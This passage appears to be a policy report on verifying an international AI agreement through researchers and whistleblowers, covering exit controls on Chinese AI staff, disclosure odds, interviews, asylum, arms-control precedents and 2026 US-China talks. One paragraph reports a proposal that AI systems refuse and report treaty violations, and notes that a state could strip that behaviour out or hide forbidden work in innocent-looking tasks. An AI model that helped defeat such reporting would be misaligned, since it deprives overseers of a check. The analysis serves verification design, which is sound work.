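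Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network, allows a rough check of Grimes's rate. It had 50,000 staff and had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected. At Grimes's rate, the chance of at least one disclosure in that time would be 95%. But most of the staff did not know the network's purpose. If only 500 people knew enough to expose it, the chance falls to 3%. If so, either the West was very lucky that Pasechnik defected, or well-informed people disclose secrets far more often than Grimes's figure implies.

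### How exit controls change the odds

Exit controls work mainly by lowering *p*. To disclose a secret, a person must be willing and must have a reasonably safe opportunity. In another invented example, 2% of staff would be willing in a given year and a quarter of those find an opportunity, so *p* is 0.5%. If exit controls reduce the share of willing staff who find an opportunity to one in twenty, *p* falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one disclosure that year from a staff of 300 falls from 78% to 26%. The example shows that a state can gain a lot of secrecy without making anybody more loyal.

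The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, which is a poor assumption when one security service watches them all. If the service is competent, every employee's chance of getting a message out is low, but a gap in its surveillance, such as a messaging app it cannot read, may give the whole staff a way to send one. A well-publicised arrest could frighten all of them in the same week.

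Shared risks of this kind make a disclosure less likely than the formula suggests. Suppose there is an even chance that surveillance works perfectly, so that *p* is zero for everyone, or that it works badly and *p* is 1%. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a disclosure from 300 people falls from 78% to about 48% (half of 95%). Adding staff cannot raise it above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that none of them can reach the verifier.

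A state can also choose who joins a secret project. If it picks people with relatives at home and a record of loyalty, their *p* will be lower than the industry average. A verifier who estimated *p* from whistleblowers at ordinary companies would be too confident that silence meant compliance.

### Fewer people to ask

Automating AI research would reduce *n*. If AI systems did most of the engineering, so that a project needed 30 people instead of 300, the chance of a disclosure within a year would fall from 78% to 14% at the higher illustrative rate, and from 26% to 3% at the lower one.

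The people who remained might also be less likely to talk. Managers would know the most but have the most to lose. Data-centre staff might be more willing to talk but would know less about what the system was doing.

A small team is also much easier to confine. Thirty researchers and their families could live in one apartment building, while 300 would need something like a small Los Alamos, and their colleagues elsewhere would notice their absence.

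Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but either would require people, adding a few potential witnesses to the conspiracy. The proposal therefore still relies partly on human whistleblowers. It also depends on AI systems recognising that their work is forbidden, which a state could make difficult by giving them only small, innocent-looking tasks.

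### Witnesses who stay at home

Exit controls could also make some people more willing to talk. A researcher who missed her sister's wedding in Canada because an official did not answer her travel application has a personal grievance against the state. In the example above, though, the share of staff willing to talk would have to rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%, to make up for the lost opportunities. Some researchers may resent the controls enough to talk, while others may see being on the list as a sign that the state values them. No one has published a survey of how Chinese AI staff feel about the controls.

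Interviews inside the country are a more promising substitute, and Iraq provides some evidence for them. The IAEA received an updated list of 430 key technical staff from Iraq's past nuclear program, with their current places of work. It interviewed 17 people at locations of its choice. At first they refused to come without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped, and eventually two accepted a private interview without a tape. The agency said most of the interviews significantly improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war.

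UNMOVIC's private interviews in Iraq were also substantive. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes a roughly four-hour interview with a senior scientist and a two-and-a-half-hour interview with a missile expert. Blix told the Council that interviews were useful despite their shortcomings.

However, the IAEA's interviewees were in an easier position than someone in a covert program would be. Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, so they could describe their current work truthfully without contradicting their government. An engineer whose government was hiding a program would have to lie to the inspectors or expose it. Home interviews may work well for confirming that a government is telling the truth, but the Iraqi case provides little evidence of how often they would catch one that is lying.

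Exit controls can make interviews inside the country easier to arrange, because the people on the list are there when inspectors ask for them. A state that sent impostors or left out people who knew about a violation would risk exposure because, as Baker and colleagues point out, anyone in the group who noticed the deception could report it.

Remote channels don't require travel. Baker and colleagues think that Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, or similar anonymous tools could still work for employees whom the state is not watching closely. These tools are more likely to help an electrician than a chief scientist, because a government has the most reason to monitor the phones and computers of the people whose travel it controls.

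Anonymous tips are also hard to assess. The verifier cannot easily tell whether a tip comes from a frightened engineer, a company trying to harm a competitor, or a security service setting a trap. The CIA suspected a trap when it ignored Adolf Tolkachev's first approaches. Baker and colleagues would discourage invented accusations by paying rewards only for claims the verifier can confirm independently.

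A tip can still be useful without proving a violation. The RAND paper recommends that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask the state for clarification, then investigate the organisation, site or employees more closely. For example, a message that a certain building in Hefei has had its own power substation since March would be enough to start an inquiry. The inspectors could then ask to see the building, and the sender would never have to meet them.

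## Could an agreement restore access to researchers?

A treaty can require a state to let its researchers meet inspectors, travel with their families and settle abroad if they report a violation. States have accepted similar terms before, though mostly weaker ones. No treaty can fully stop a government from intimidating witnesses where inspectors can't see it.

### What the 2025 draft agreement provides

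In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, as well as their family members and close associates. Governments would have to prevent reprisals, including visa cancellation and "restriction of movement". They would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit.

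The draft's ban on reprisals protects only people who have reported something. A rule that everyone in an industry needs approval to travel abroad is not a reprisal, because it applied to a whistleblower before she reported anything. The draft has no general clause on exit controls, so a state could join, keep all its travel restrictions and add new ones, provided it did not use them to punish whistleblowers.

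Enforcement is also weak against the two most powerful members. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, orders short-notice inspections by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also requires the agreement's technical body to give both governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese laboratory would therefore go to Beijing. Another clause protects her identity, but if only 20 people knew what she reported, removing her name would not hide her for long. She might be safer reporting directly to the American government, which the draft also allows.

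### Declared lists of staff

A treaty could require each state to declare its key researchers, with their employers and workplaces, and to give notice when one of them moves. Verifiers would then have the names they need for interviews. The draft agreement mentions monitoring researchers' employment only as a possible measure, but it requires states to update their register of chip clusters at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A staff list could follow a similar schedule.

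The commentary estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It also cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. A verifier could manage a list of 5,000 names, but a list of the people Luan meant would be very useful to a foreign recruiter.

One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work and in touch with colleagues abroad. The centre funded their projects, which gave them a reason to make themselves known. AI researchers with well-paid jobs have less need for such funding, although a ban on their research could change that.

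The strongest objection is that a list could put people in danger. In 2007 the UN Security Council named the Iranian scientists Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani in a sanctions resolution. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead in 2020. Abbasi survived a bomb attack in 2010 but died in Israeli strikes in June 2025. Israel surely had its own sources, so the UN list may have made no difference, but a government asked to declare its best AI researchers would remember these cases.

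Encryption could reduce this risk. Philippe, Glaser and Felten have proposed that states deposit encrypted declarations of their nuclear warheads and open them one part at a time. A state could deposit a staff list in the same way and reveal only the names the verifier draws for interview. The state could not change the list later without detection, and a foreign intelligence service would see only a small part of it.

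### Private interviews at home and abroad

Arms control treaties often allow interviews without guaranteeing privacy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, representatives of the inspected state attend interviews and may object to questions they consider irrelevant. The draft agreement would likewise let a researcher's home state oversee her interview "to ensure no misconduct". This gives researchers less protection than the neutral locations and safety guarantees that Scher and Thiergart recommended, even though Scher is an author of both documents. An observer can protect a company's secrets, but a researcher who wanted to accuse her government would have to do so in front of one of its officials.

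The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 is a better precedent for privacy, because it lets Red Cross delegates interview prisoners of war without witnesses. An AI agreement could let inspectors interview researchers regularly on the same terms, and forbid officials to question the researchers afterwards. This ban would be hard to enforce, because only the researcher and the official would know about a breach.

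Governments also have reason to distrust inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. In a private meeting, an inspector who was also an intelligence officer could ask an engineer how a model was trained or offer them a job. Using inspectors from third countries and a fixed list of questions would reduce this danger, but a state could not check what was said without ending the meeting's privacy.

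Interviewing researchers at a neutral site would give them more protection from their home government. Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to interview people outside Iraq, though nobody left the country under it. An AI agreement could improve on this by drawing names at random from a list, so that an invitation would not suggest suspicion. Before the draw, the state would promise exit permission for everyone on the list and for their spouses and children.

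Suppose inspectors interview 100 people a year, chosen at random from a list of 5,000, and 30 people on the list secretly work on a forbidden project. Each has a 2% chance of being chosen, so the chance that inspectors meet at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Over five years it is about 95%, if the same 30 people stay on the project. The chance would be zero if the state left all 30 off the list, and anyone the inspectors do meet may still say nothing.

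The main objection to family travel is that it makes emigration easy. A state that has kept its best engineers at home would have to send them abroad with the relatives who give them a reason to return. It would probably want the host country to promise to send everyone back, but then whistleblowers would lose the refuge they need. The host could let only whistleblowers stay, but then anyone who stayed would reveal that she was one, and anyone who wanted to emigrate would have a reason to invent a violation.

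### Asylum

Countries can offer asylum without waiting for a treaty. The draft's commentary cites a 1949 American law that let the country admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but according to the commentary, states may need to add explicit protection for AI whistleblowers.

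A safe-conduct document helps a researcher who is still in her own country only if its border officers honour the document, and they work for the government she has accused. Offering asylum also gives a suspicious state another reason to keep its researchers from travelling.

The clause would also bind the United States. China would have to offer asylum to an American engineer who reported a secret project in Nevada, and Washington might regard that engineer much as it does Edward Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013. The commentary acknowledges that some might likewise see financial rewards as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries."

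### Would a travel control count as concealment?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the SALT I Interim Agreement, which limited missile launchers. Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain nearly identical rules that barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification and from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. The concealment rule did not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so shipyards that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

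A limit on researchers' travel would probably not break these rules, because it doesn't block a satellite's view. The draft agreement copies both promises but defines national technical means as satellites, signals interception, cyber operations and other remote sensing, which leaves out human sources. At most, keeping a researcher at home makes her phone and laptop harder for a foreign service to reach.

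A state could also say that its travel controls protect trade secrets and that any concealment is accidental. The Cold War record suggests that an innocent purpose does not always satisfy the other side. In the 1970s the United States put shelters over missile silos to keep off the weather during construction. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid what was underneath. The two sides discussed the complaint in a commission under the ABM Treaty, and the United States made the shelters smaller and later changed how it used them.

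As written, the exemption for existing practices covered building work and would not apply to travel rules. But if negotiators wrote a similar exemption for personnel rules, it could cover China's approval requirement, because that requirement predates the agreement. Any state that expected such a negotiation would have a reason to impose controls before an agreement was reached. The 2025 draft leaves the exemption out. Negotiators who wanted to keep it could set an earlier cut-off date, or exempt a control only if the state had declared it and the number of people it covered.

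SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, offers a better model. It let each side encrypt the data its missiles sent back during tests, except when encryption impeded verification. An AI agreement could similarly let states control travel for their own reasons, except when a control impedes verification. It would be difficult to decide when the exception applies. The United States complained about Soviet encryption but did not want to say which data it needed, since that would have revealed its intelligence methods. Similarly, a verifier that protested that one engineer's absence impeded verification would reveal its interest in her.

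A narrower clause would be easier to apply. It would allow states to restrict travel but require them to let anyone selected for an interview leave the country with their family. Inspectors would know whenever a state refused. The clause would not restore the casual conversations at conferences from which foreigners learn so much, and no state is likely to promise to permit those.

### The right to leave

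Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary for purposes such as national security, public order or the rights of others. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, said that a state may not stop a person from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

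China's reported approval requirement would be hard to justify under this standard. Nobody has published the rule, so it is difficult to show that the restriction is provided by law. Restricting a founder's husband or children, who probably know no secrets, would be even harder to justify.

But China is not bound by Article 12, because it signed the Covenant in 1998 and has not ratified it. Until a signatory decides whether to ratify, it must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, which is a much weaker duty than obeying each article. The United States ratified in 1992, so an AI agreement that relied on the Covenant would bind only one of the two main parties. The agreement would need its own travel clause, and after 28 years without ratifying, China is more likely to accept a right to attend interviews than a general right to leave.

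### The restricting state's case

A government can have good reasons to restrict its researchers even if it isn't hiding a violation. Rivals recruit its engineers with large bonuses, and people working for intelligence services may approach them at conferences. Meng Wanzhou's arrest in Canada gives Chinese officials a recent reason to fear foreign travel. They can also point out that Americans with security clearances must report private trips abroad, and that American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States.

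Officials could also defend travel controls on safety grounds. China's Commerce Ministry defends its draft export controls as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times. The draft agreement gives this argument some support, because it forbids states to assist prohibited research by teaching, supervising or facilitating collaboration. A state that let an expert in a forbidden training method take a job in a country outside the agreement could be accused of assisting prohibited research there. Complying may therefore involve some control over researchers' movements.

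These are reasonable grounds for asking what job a researcher is taking abroad, but weaker grounds for refusing her a two-day interview with inspectors in Geneva. The host country could also address the fear of arrest. When witnesses travel abroad to give evidence, the UN convention against organised crime, which both China and the United States have ratified, protects them from arrest for earlier acts. An AI agreement could copy that rule, though the rule would not stop foreign intelligence services from trying to recruit people.

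The United States might find the terms just as hard to accept, because equal rules would let Chinese inspectors meet privately with engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### People or chips

Counting chips depends much less on a government letting people talk. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. The draft agreement rates ways for foreign verifiers to find chip clusters of different sizes, measured in H100 chips or their equivalent:

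| Method | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating | No rating |
| Electricity use | Very useful | No rating | No rating | No rating |
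| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

The ratings are judgments rather than test results. The high rating for whistleblowers partly reflects an expectation that states would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, and that people in a secret project would then share that fear. The ratings don't separately account for exit controls, which would reduce the value of the last two rows but barely affect the first four.

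A verifier would learn more about large training runs from chip records and access to data centres than from interviewing researchers abroad. A state that accepted inspectors in its data centres but kept its researchers at home would give up more secrecy than one that let its researchers travel but refused inspectors. Chip checks would be much less useful for monitoring research on new methods, which may need little hardware.

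People-based methods could also start sooner. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year, but they assume strong political support, so the rating doesn't mean a government would agree to the interviews.

### Washington and Shenzhen

The current talks between the United States and China are far from restoring access to researchers. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump said the United States was ahead and "I'm not looking to open it up."

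*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the dialogue's aims before he left for China. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether a formal session took place in November.

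Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline.

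None of these accounts mentions interviews with researchers, whistleblowers or travel restrictions. Officials may have discussed them privately, but that seems unlikely so early. A hypothetical timetable in the draft agreement starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels and leaves negotiation over research restrictions and their verification until later. The incident channel and the exchange of testing practices belong to the early steps.

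Even those steps need specialists to meet, and some of the Chinese ones probably need permission to travel. An agreement could start modestly by giving standing exit permission to the experts each side names to the dialogue. Those experts would reveal few secrets, since they would know they were speaking for their governments, and the arrangement would show whether Beijing would exempt anyone from its travel controls for the sake of an agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
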